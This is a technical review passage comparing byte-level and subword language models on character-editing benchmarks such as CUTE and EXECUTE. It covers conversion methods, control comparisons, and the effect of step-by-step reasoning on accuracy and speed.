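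In Bolmo, only the layers taken from Olmo have attention, and they work on patches. In Edman and Fraser's experiments, attention between individual bytes mattered more for letter edits than any other part of the network. Bolmo's recurrent layers can carry information from one byte to another, but only through a summary of limited size.

In the first stage of the conversion, Minixhofer and colleagues kept Olmo's layers fixed and trained the new parts to imitate the original model on 9.8 billion tokens of text. One new part has to divide text into patches where Olmo's tokenizer would split it. The right split can depend on what comes next, since "there" followed by a space is a complete word, but "there" followed by "f" is probably the start of "therefore". So Bolmo looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt, and its boundaries soon matched the tokenizer's more than 99% of the time. It can't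 look ahead while writing, so it predicts each byte and whether a patch ends there at the same time.

The layer that reads bytes also had to learn to replace Olmo's token embeddings. Minixhofer and colleagues ran this layer's output and the original embeddings through Olmo's first four layers, and trained the byte layer to make the two results as similar as possible.

The layers that write bytes learned to give each patch the same probability that Olmo gives the matching token. For the token "the", the goal is:

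P(t) × P(h after "t") × P(e and end of patch after "th") = Olmo's probability for "the"

In the second stage, Minixhofer and colleagues trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens of text. The model no longer had to imitate Olmo's predictions and could learn to use information about individual bytes.

Results from the smaller Bolmo 1B suggest that most of the improvement in letter skills happens in the second stage. OLMo 2 1B, the model it was converted from, scored 27.5% on CUTE. Bolmo 1B scored 28.8% after the first stage and 60.0% after the second. Switching to byte input and output therefore barely changed the score while the model's main layers stayed fixed. This is unsurprising, since the first stage mainly trains the model to behave like the original.

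### The letter exercises in Bolmo's training data

Minixhofer and colleagues added CUTE-style training data to the ordinary text. They used CUTE's code to generate exercises from a list of 150,000 English words, none of which appear in the test. The exercises included spelling words, reversing them, and deleting, substituting and swapping letters. They evidently covered insertion too, because Edman and Fraser took training examples for 12 of CUTE's 14 tasks from this data.

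Minixhofer and colleagues report that without such exercises, byte-level models didn't learn these skills during the short conversion. They give no scores for those models, but the observation fits the poor results of BLT and AU-Net 2, which had no such exercises. They suggest that longer training, more varied data or larger byte-level parts might also teach these skills.

The two papers give different figures for the amount of CUTE-style data. Minixhofer and colleagues say they generated about 75 million tokens, while Edman and Fraser say Bolmo's training included 21 million. Both figures can be right, because Bolmo didn't train on everything in the collection. The full collection had about 172 billion tokens, and the two stages used 49.1 billion. If the exercises were spread evenly, Bolmo saw about

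75 million × 49.1 / 172 = 21 million tokens of them.

The 75 million figure is the amount available, and roughly 21 million was used. Either way, the exercises made up about 0.04% of the data.

Edman and Fraser think this small share explains why Bolmo scored lower than their much smaller models, most of which got over 90% after training on CUTE tasks alone. The absolute number of exercises can't be the reason. Even if each exercise took 200 tokens, Bolmo would have trained on about 100,000 of them, while the smaller models trained on only 6,000, each used five times. The scores aren't fully comparable, though, because Edman and Fraser's averages leave out the similarity tasks.

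### How much of Bolmo's gain came from bytes

For the control, Minixhofer and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 39.3 billion tokens from the same collection, with the same batch size and optimizer. Olmo's original layers therefore received the same number of updates in both models. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 after further training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
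| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science and medicine, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |

Bolmo scored 21.7 points higher than Olmo 3 on CUTE, but further training alone raised Olmo 3's score by 16.0 points. That leaves 5.7 points, about a quarter of the gain, for the switch to bytes. On EXECUTE, further training accounts for 14.1 points of the 16.5-point gain and the switch to bytes for 2.4.

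Bolmo is vastly better than the original Olmo 3 at understanding characters, as Minixhofer and colleagues say. The control, which had similar training to Bolmo, is a fairer comparison, and Bolmo's advantage over it is modest, at about a fifth fewer errors on CUTE. That advantage gives some support to their view that byte-level models learn about characters sooner.

The 16.0 points may reflect learning the answer format rather than better knowledge of letters. Olmo 3 was a base model, and some base models do badly on CUTE because they don't answer in the expected form. Thousands of exercises in the same format could correct this. Learning the format might also explain why EXECUTE scores rose so much in other languages, although all the exercises were in English.

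Bolmo's advantage on letter edits could also be larger than its 5.7-point average lead. Minixhofer and colleagues report only the average over CUTE's 14 tasks, so the lead adds up to about 80 points across them. If it all came from the four letter edits, Bolmo would be ahead by an average of about 20 points on those tasks. But it could just as well come from spelling, containment or word edits.

Even 20 points would be far less than the nearly 70 points between Wang and colleagues' largest byte-level and subword models. Those byte-level models were flat and were trained intensively on the tasks, while Bolmo runs most of its layers on patches, and letter exercises made up only a small share of its training data. Edman and Fraser blame both the layout and the small share of exercises, but acknowledge that converting a subword model to the interleaved layout they recommend may require a new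 method.

The control isn't perfect because Bolmo's new parts were trained on an extra 9.8 billion tokens in the first stage, though they needed this since they started from random values. Minixhofer and colleagues also report only one final 7B conversion and one control, so it's unclear how much the gap would vary between training runs.

Bolmo scored 6.4 points below Olmo 3 in mathematics, but the control also lost 5.5 points, even though its tokens did not change. Most of Bolmo's loss therefore seems to come from the further training, perhaps because the new data was less varied than Olmo 3's original data.

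### Earlier byte-level models on the same tests

The control also scored much higher than the earlier byte-level models that Minixhofer and colleagues tested, none of which is known to have had CUTE-style training. BLT, TFree-Hat and EvaByte all scored at least 18 points lower on CUTE. The gap was wider on EXECUTE, where the control scored 69.2%, EvaByte 43.8% and TFree-Hat 41.6%. A subword model with some training on these tasks can therefore easily outscore a byte-level model without it.

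EvaByte's low score is the most surprising because EvaByte is a flat byte model. In *EvaByte*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues report training it from scratch on 1.5 trillion bytes, about a fifth of the data used for comparable subword models. To save computation, they replaced standard attention, which stores every earlier position separately, with a version that summarizes earlier text in chunks. This might make it harder for the model to find and copy individual letters, but they didn't test that.

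Bolmo 1B scored more than 20 points higher than BLT 1B and both H-Net models, and 32.5 points higher than OLMo 2 1B. But there is no continued-training control at the 1B size, and the 7B results suggest that much of the gain may have come from the exercises.

### Qwen3.8-27B as a flat byte model

Zhang and colleagues converted a larger model without patches. They kept the 256 single-byte tokens in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, along with a few special codes, and deleted all the longer tokens. This left 384 entries and cut the language model from 26.9 to 24.4 billion parameters. All 64 layers remain and process every byte. Sixteen have full attention, and the other 48 are a kind of recurrent layer.

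Right after this change, the model predicted text very poorly because it had rarely seen ordinary words split into single bytes. Its prediction error on English was 4.43 bits per byte, compared with 0.59 for the original, but fell to 0.58 after 100 training steps. Its error on Chinese caught up with the original's only late in training. The original model never represents 99.4% of Chinese characters as separate bytes, so the converted model had to learn nearly all of them in a new form.

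The model first trained on dictionary entries for 12,126 Chinese characters, entries for Chinese and English words, and general conversations. A second phase added Wikipedia articles, which supplied 54% of all the text the model learned to predict. The original Qwen model wrote the answers in the dictionary exercises and conversations. Zhang and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that a model loses fewer skills when it learns from its own answers than from text written by others. Training took 179 hours on eight H200 processors.

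After the first phase, the model couldn't give the Chinese equivalent of any of 12 English technical terms, even when allowed to reason first. It answered 11 of the 12 correctly when the question was in English and asked for an explanation in Chinese. It had retained the concepts but lost their connection to the Chinese words. During the second phase it recovered all 12.

### Letter edits in English

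The table compares direct answers from the two versions, with the original's score first and the byte version's second. CUTE has 400 questions per task here, and EXECUTE has 200.

| Task | CUTE, English | EXECUTE, English | EXECUTE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.5 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Inverse spelling | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Character containment | 83.8 / 94.0 | 94.0 / 96.0 | 99.5 / 100.0 |
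| Character deletion | 67.5 / 82.8 | 73.5 / 88.5 | 96.0 / 99.0 |
| Character insertion | 21.2 / 44.2 | 11.5 / 40.5 | 65.5 / 99.5 |
| Character substitution | 37.2 / 71.2 | 42.5 / 67.0 | 83.5 / 93.0 |
| Character swapping | 11.0 / 22.5 | 11.5 / 25.0 | 48.5 / 91.5 |
| Similarity in spelling | 68.0 / 84.5 | none | none |
| Word insertion | 98.0 / 98.2 | 97.5 / 98.5 | 56.0 / 79.0 |
| Word swapping | 76.8 / 92.8 | 85.5 / 88.5 | 48.5 / 72.0 |
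| Average, all tasks | 75.2 / 84.0 | 76.0 / 83.2 | 81.6 / 93.9 |

The CUTE average rose by only 8.8 points because the original model already did very well on spelling and most word tasks. On the four tasks that involve editing letters, the average rose from 34% to 55%. EXECUTE, which uses different English words, showed almost the same increase, from 35% to 55%. With this many questions, gains of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

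The byte version still got fewer than half of the English insertions right and only about a quarter of the swaps, although every layer works on bytes. Wang and colleagues' smallest flat byte model has less than a hundredth as many parameters, but it did both tasks almost perfectly after training on them. Access to letters evidently helped Qwen, but its direct answers remained unreliable without such training.

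The score for similarity in spelling also rose, from 68.0% to 84.5%. After correction for guessing, the improvement is larger, from 36% to 69%.

### Chinese characters

The byte version improved even more on Chinese edits, inserting characters correctly 99.5% of the time and swapping them correctly 91.5% of the time. The original model received many Chinese characters as separate tokens, but it also had tokens for whole words of two or more characters, which may have caused some of its errors. Chinese words are short, so swapping two characters often just reverses the word.

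Zhang and colleagues also wrote their own test of 15 Chinese tasks. The average rose from 54.4% to 64.0%, but some scores fell sharply.

| Task | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a character | 62.0 | 94.5 |
| Insert a character | 40.5 | 68.0 |
| Substitute a character | 53.0 | 85.5 |
| Swap two characters | 13.0 | 50.5 |
| Count characters | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| Reverse the text | 6.0 | 25.5 |
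| Name a character's radical | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| Give a character's pronunciation | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Count a character's strokes | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| Choose the character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 |

The bytes of a Chinese character don't show how it sounds or how many strokes it has, so a model has to memorize these facts. The original subword model had linked them to tokens, but the byte version had to link them to sequences of three bytes. It didn't fully relearn the pronunciations, even though its dictionary exercises included them for the same list of characters that the test uses.

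Forgotten pronunciations probably don't explain the whole drop on homophones (characters that sound the same). The byte version gave the correct pronunciation of a single character 91.5% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get the pronunciations of both the given character and the matching one right about 84% of the time, but it chose the right answer only 57.5% of the time. It picked the first of the four options in 71 of its 85 wrong answers. It seems to be worse at recalling and comparing several pronunciations without writing them down than at recalling one.

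The model also lost abilities in languages that were missing from its new training data. Zhang and colleagues ran a small test with three questions in each of 22 languages. The byte version could copy a sentence in all 22 but correctly answered a simple question about a capital city in only 13, while the original answered it correctly in all 22. As with Chinese strokes and pronunciations, the model could copy text exactly without having kept its knowledge.

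### How far to trust the Qwen result

The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues compared the byte version with the original Qwen model, not with a subword control that had continued training on the same dictionary entries, conversations and articles. For Bolmo, comparing only with the original model would have made the effect of bytes look almost four times as large as the comparison with such a control suggests.

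The same mistake is less likely here, because Zhang and colleagues list no letter-editing exercises in the training data. The largest gains were also mostly on tasks where access to characters should help, while English word insertion, deletion and substitution hardly changed. English word swapping was an exception, rising by 16.0 points on CUTE but only 3.0 on EXECUTE. The original model already had access to the words as separate units, so something other than access to letters may also have changed.

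If the gain does come from bytes, any of three differences could explain why Minixhofer and colleagues saw no such improvement without exercises. Qwen3.8 is almost four times as large as Olmo 3 7B, it had already learned to follow instructions, and its conversion kept every layer on bytes. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

Zhang and colleagues converted the model once and ran each test once. They published their test questions and scoring code but not the model's weights or its training data, so others can't check the scores directly. They also didn't systematically check whether test questions appeared in the training data. The result is promising evidence that bytes help a large model edit letters without special practice, but a control and an independent replication are still needed. The result also applies only to direct answers, since the overall gap on CUTE nearly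 disappears when both versions reason first.

### The cost in speed

Bolmo is only slightly slower than Olmo 3 because most of its layers still process one patch at a time. It writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3, and takes about 1 second to read a 72,000-byte prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for Olmo 3. Bolmo can also be trained to use longer patches, which make it faster but gradually less accurate. At about 6.6 bytes per patch, it becomes faster than Olmo 3.

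The flat conversion slows the model much more. On the same graphics card, the original Qwen model generated 115 English characters per second and the byte version 24, and Chinese output slowed by about as much. Reading long prompts slowed even more, though Zhang and colleagues attribute about half of that slowdown to software that isn't yet optimized for byte input. Running all their general benchmarks took 36 hours with the byte version and less than eight with the original.

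A small extra network that guesses several bytes ahead for the main model to check could recover some of the lost speed. It didn't fit in the memory of the card Zhang and colleagues used for the comparison, but on other hardware it made the byte version about 3.3 times as fast for a single user. They estimate that the network would bring Chinese output to 70% to 80% of the original model's speed, or about 40% when the model serves 16 users at once.

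Writing in bytes also creates new kinds of errors. A Chinese character takes three bytes, each chosen separately, and one wrong byte can produce a different character or invalid text. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that blocks invalid sequences, but it can't catch a valid but incorrect character. The converted model also repeated some sequence of eight units in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model given the same questions. Further training reduced the repetition but made the model worse at mathematics or led it to skip most of its reasoning.

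## What step-by-step reasoning does to the gap

Most of the scores so far are for direct answers, but many current models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. This lets a subword model spell out a word and then edit it letter by letter. On CUTE, thinking mode raised the original Qwen3.8-27B's average from 75.2% to 89.4% and the byte version's from 84.0% to 91.2%, which narrowed the gap from 8.8 points to 1.8. The subword model still made about four times as many mistakes on letter edits as the byte version in thinking mode, and reasoning often took hundreds or thousands of tokens for a one-word answer.

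### Spelling the word out first

Suppose a subword model has to add "b" after every "e" in "there". To answer directly, it must choose tokens that spell "thebreb", even though it did not receive the letters of "there" separately. If it first writes "t h e r e", each letter becomes its own token, which the model can read in all later steps. Adding "b" after every "e" is now much like adding "is" after every "the" in a sentence, which large subword models do almost perfectly. The model writes "t h e b r e b", then removes the spaces and answers "thebreb".

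Step-by-step reasoning starts with spelling out the word, which subword models already do well. The letters are then available to the model from the first layer, whereas Hiraoka and Inui found that a model that answers directly has to recover most of them in later layers.

Each step can still go wrong. The model might misspell the word, miss the second "e" and write "t h e b r e", or join the letters into the familiar "there" instead of "thebreb".

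In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 1,000 common English words with models from 2023 and 2024. They compared it with a prompt containing four solved examples and with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning without telling the model to separate the letters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

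| Model and task | Four examples | Ordinary reasoning | Letters spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, insertion | 16.2 | 5.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, insertion | 40.4 | 46.2 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, insertion | 7.1 | 12.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, insertion | 11.0 | 10.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5, substitution | 43.9 | 50.6 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, substitution | 65.1 | 78.8 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, substitution | 33.1 | 31.0 | 73.2 |
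| Gemma 2 9B, substitution | 29.5 | 44.4 | 69.4 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped only sometimes, and it made GPT-3.5 worse at insertion. Spelling out the letters helped every model on both tasks. The benefit seems to come mainly from separating the letters, not from writing more text, although the prompts differed in other ways.

Xiong and colleagues also measured each step separately. Accuracy was at least 99.3% for spelling the word, 89.2% to 93.7% for editing the letters, and only 63.6% to 68.5% for rejoining them. Joining letters is easy in CUTE's inverse spelling task, where the result is always a common word. An edited word usually isn't a common word, and the models tended to "correct" it. Asked to add "q" after the "s" in "movies", one wrote "movies" instead of "moviesq". Another common mistake was to change only the first of several matching letters, such as writing "dxta"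 when asked to replace every "a" in "data" with "x".

Writing out the letters helps only if the model does it before answering. When Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether "hello" contains an "a", it immediately answered yes. It then went through all five letters, correctly identified each as not an "a", and still gave yes as the final answer.

### Counting letters with and without written steps

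An earlier experiment (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024, *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*) separates the effect of giving a model individual letters from the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o mini had to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. The strings were either unbroken text, which the tokenizer divides into chunks of several letters, or had quotation marks and commas that make each letter a separate token. The table shows the percentage of strings counted correctly, out of 1,000 for each score.

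| Length of string | Unbroken, direct | Unbroken, with reasoning | Separate letters, direct | Separate letters, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 30.1 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 letters | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 letters | 6.4 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

The models needed both separate letters and step-by-step reasoning to count well. Zhang, Cao and You explain that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can update a running total only a limited number of times before it answers. If it writes down the total after each letter, it can continue from that total at the next step. This works badly when the model doesn't know how many a's a token contains, because one wrong number throws off every later total. On the longer unbroken strings, reasoning lowered the score.

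GPT-4o mini could have split the unbroken strings itself, but a random run of a's and b's is probably harder to spell out than a common word. The experiment may therefore understate how much reasoning helps with ordinary words.

Byte-level models are also inaccurate at counting characters when they answer without step-by-step reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues had the Qwen pair count Chinese characters and answer directly, the byte version was right 36.5% of the time and the original 12.0%. In thinking mode, the byte version scored 100% and the original 93%.

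Models count some letters more accurately than others, even when the letters are separated and the models write out their steps. In similar experiments, *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports that models counted "b" 3 to 14 percentage points more accurately than "a". The paper suggests that the embeddings of common letters such as "a" contain more unrelated information about language, which interferes with counting. If that is right, byte-level models might have the same difficulty, since they also have an embedding for each letter.

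Newer subword models count letters much better, but they still have trouble with some words. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting the letters in a word. Direct answers were right 97.7% of the time for single-token words and 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. When the models reasoned step by step first, accuracy rose to 100% and 75%. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline on words with more tokens to letters hidden inside tokens, but these words are also usually longer, so part of the decline may come from having more letters to count.

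### Reasoning models on character tasks

The models in Xiong and colleagues' study needed instructions to spell out words. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of steps by default, and large ones often separate the characters without being told. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports this behavior in practical tasks, such as working out the text that results from a series of keystrokes and deletions. The paper compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, and includes OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high reasoning settings. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers and then the average number of tokens used.

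| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the text from keystrokes* | 0 / 21 | 94 / 2,102 | 95 / 676 | 98 / 1,997 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein codes | 77 / 485 | 85 / 3,150 | 86 / 1,447 | 98 / 3,768 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 70 / 1,366 | 77 / 10,151 | 20 / 619 | 47 / 3,325 |
| Find diagonal lines on a game board* | 30 / 2,213 | 81 / 13,801 | 42 / 2,069 | 97 / 13,037 |

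A subword model's skill with characters can depend heavily on how much it writes before answering. DeepSeek-V3 reconstructed none of the texts from keystrokes, while R1 reconstructed 94% but used about a hundred times as many tokens. On the game board, o4-mini fell from 97% to 42% when it had less room to reason. The token figures for tasks marked with asterisks also include a related task.

Reasoning helped small models less. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, made from Qwen 2.5, was no better than the ordinary Qwen model on most tasks. On one set of maps made of characters, it scored 11%, against 29% for Qwen. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model did much better than its ordinary counterpart on maps but worse on the game board.

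More reasoning doesn't always help, either. Hou and colleagues controlled how much the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote when converting biological sequences, by stopping it early or inserting "Wait" where it would have finished. Its accuracy peaked around 2,000 tokens and then fell. Part of the decline may come from forcing the model to continue after it had found an answer.

Larni and colleagues also found that thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at identifying palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four solved examples. Without examples, thinking raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. They suggest that reasoning can interfere with tasks a model already does well. Another possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that the examples discouraged the model from checking the letters carefully because they showed only the answer.

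Levenshtein distance, the measure behind CUTE's spelling similarity task, remained difficult for most models in their study. GPT-OSS-20B, which they tested only in thinking mode, got it right 89.0% of the time when given four examples. No other model scored above 43.0%, with or without thinking. To calculate the distance, a model has to compare possible sequences of edits rather than go through the letters once. When models had to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best score was 6.75%. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so spelling one out would take thousands of tokens.

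### The Qwen pair in thinking mode

None of these studies compares a byte-level model with a subword model. Zhang and colleagues appear to have made the only such comparison in thinking mode, between Qwen3.8-27B and its byte-level version. They asked both models 100 questions from each of CUTE's 14 tasks. The original model could write up to 4,096 tokens per answer and the byte-level version up to 16,384 bytes.

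The table shows the thinking-mode scores on the tasks where the two differed most, and how many answers reached the length limit.

| Task | Original, score | Byte version, score | Original, at limit | Byte version, at limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter deletion | 94 | 98 | 1 | 2 |
| Letter insertion | 85 | 95 | 2 | 0 |
| Letter substitution | 88 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter swapping | 94 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
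| Similarity in spelling | 67 | 48 | 33 | 53 |
| Word deletion | 64 | 56 | 36 | 43 |
| Word substitution | 90 | 94 | 8 | 2 |
| Word swapping | 77 | 96 | 23 | 3 |
| All 14 tasks | 89.4 | 91.2 | 106 | 106 |

On the four letter-editing tasks, the original model's average score rose from 34% with direct answers to 90% with thinking, and the byte version's rose from 55% to 97.5%. Thinking added 56 points to the original's score, while switching to bytes without thinking added 21. With thinking, the gap between the two versions shrank from 21 points to 7.

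The 7-point gap still means considerably more errors for the original, which got 39 of the 400 letter edits wrong, compared with 10 for the byte version. The 10-point gap on insertion could be partly due to chance, since there were only 100 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap across all four edits. Very few of these errors came from the length limit, so the original must usually have gone wrong while spelling, editing or joining the letters.

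The byte version fell behind on word deletion and similarity in spelling, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to reasoning that never finished. The word deletion scores support this. The original got all 64 of the answers it finished right and reached the limit on the other 36, while the byte version got 56 right, reached the limit on 43, and got one wrong. Both models had deleted words correctly more than 96% of the time when they answered directly, so step-by-step reasoning made them much worse at an easy task.

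Leaving out these two tasks makes the byte version's overall lead larger. The original's scores on the other 12 tasks add up to 1,120 and the byte version's to 1,173, so the averages are:

1,120 / 12 = 93.3% for the original

1,173 / 12 = 97.8% for the byte version

The gap is then 4.4 points, up from 1.9 for the full averages. But this choice favors the byte version, because it removes the tasks where that version most often ran out of room and keeps word swapping, where the original ran out of room 23 times and the byte version only three. Without word swapping, the averages are 94.8% and 97.9%, a gap of about 3 points.

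Across all 14 tasks, each model reached the limit 106 times. If all those answers had been right, the averages would be about 97% and 99%, again roughly 2 points apart. The overall average is therefore less useful than the scores on letter edits, where few answers reached the limit.

Zhang and colleagues treat endless reasoning as a problem specific to byte-level models, pointing out that these models make more separate choices per word and that the byte version's training never rewarded it for stopping after very long reasoning. These may be real difficulties, but the original model reached its length limit just as often on CUTE, so bytes can't be the main cause there. The original's limit may also have been tighter, because the two limits allow the same amount of text when tokens average four bytes, but a token that holds a space and one letter covers only two bytes.

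This comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for direct answers. The scores with step-by-step reasoning are also somewhat random, because the models sampled their words instead of always picking the most likely one.

### What reasoning can't recover

Reasoning had a similar effect on Chinese character edits. With reasoning, the byte version swapped two characters correctly 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the original. On reversing a text, the byte version scored 93% and the original scored 59%.

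On facts about characters, however, the byte version scored lower with thinking than without it. Its accuracy fell from 47.0% to 34% on stroke counts and from 91.5% to 88% on pronunciation. The original's accuracy on stroke counts rose from 63.0% to 69%. Written steps can't supply a character's stroke count if the model no longer has it stored.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the byte version's score on choosing characters that sound the same from 57.5% to 88%, presumably because it could write down the pronunciations and compare them. It still scored 11 points below the original.

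### What the extra tokens cost

A model can spell out "there", write the edited letters and give the answer in fewer than 20 tokens, but in practice models also restate the question, check their work and start again. Zhang and colleagues report that the original Qwen needed hundreds to thousands of tokens per item to do well on character tasks. When removing a word from a short sentence, it averaged 3,306 tokens, which takes almost two and a half minutes at the 22.9 tokens per second they measured on one graphics card. The byte version averaged about 10,000 bytes on its two worst tasks, or nearly seven minutes per item at its measured speed.

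A subword model needs this extra reasoning only when it works with letters, while a flat byte model is slower on everything it writes. For every 1,000 characters of ordinary English, the byte version of Qwen took about 41 seconds and the original about nine. The original could write about 740 tokens of reasoning in the 32 seconds it saves. For someone who mostly asks for ordinary text and occasionally for a letter edit, the subword model with thinking would probably be faster overall. If most of the work is letter edits, a byte-level model that can do them directly has the advantage.

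Reasoning may also be too slow for a program that needs an immediate reply or handles millions of short strings, because it can take hundreds of tokens per item. Without it, a subword model is limited to its direct answers. Larni and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to calculate edit distance and to find text by its position.

Results from the byte version of Qwen probably underestimate how much bytes can save, because the model was not trained on letter edits. Nobody appears to have compared a byte-level model trained on such edits, like those of Wang and colleagues, with a subword model that has had the same training and can also reason before it answers.
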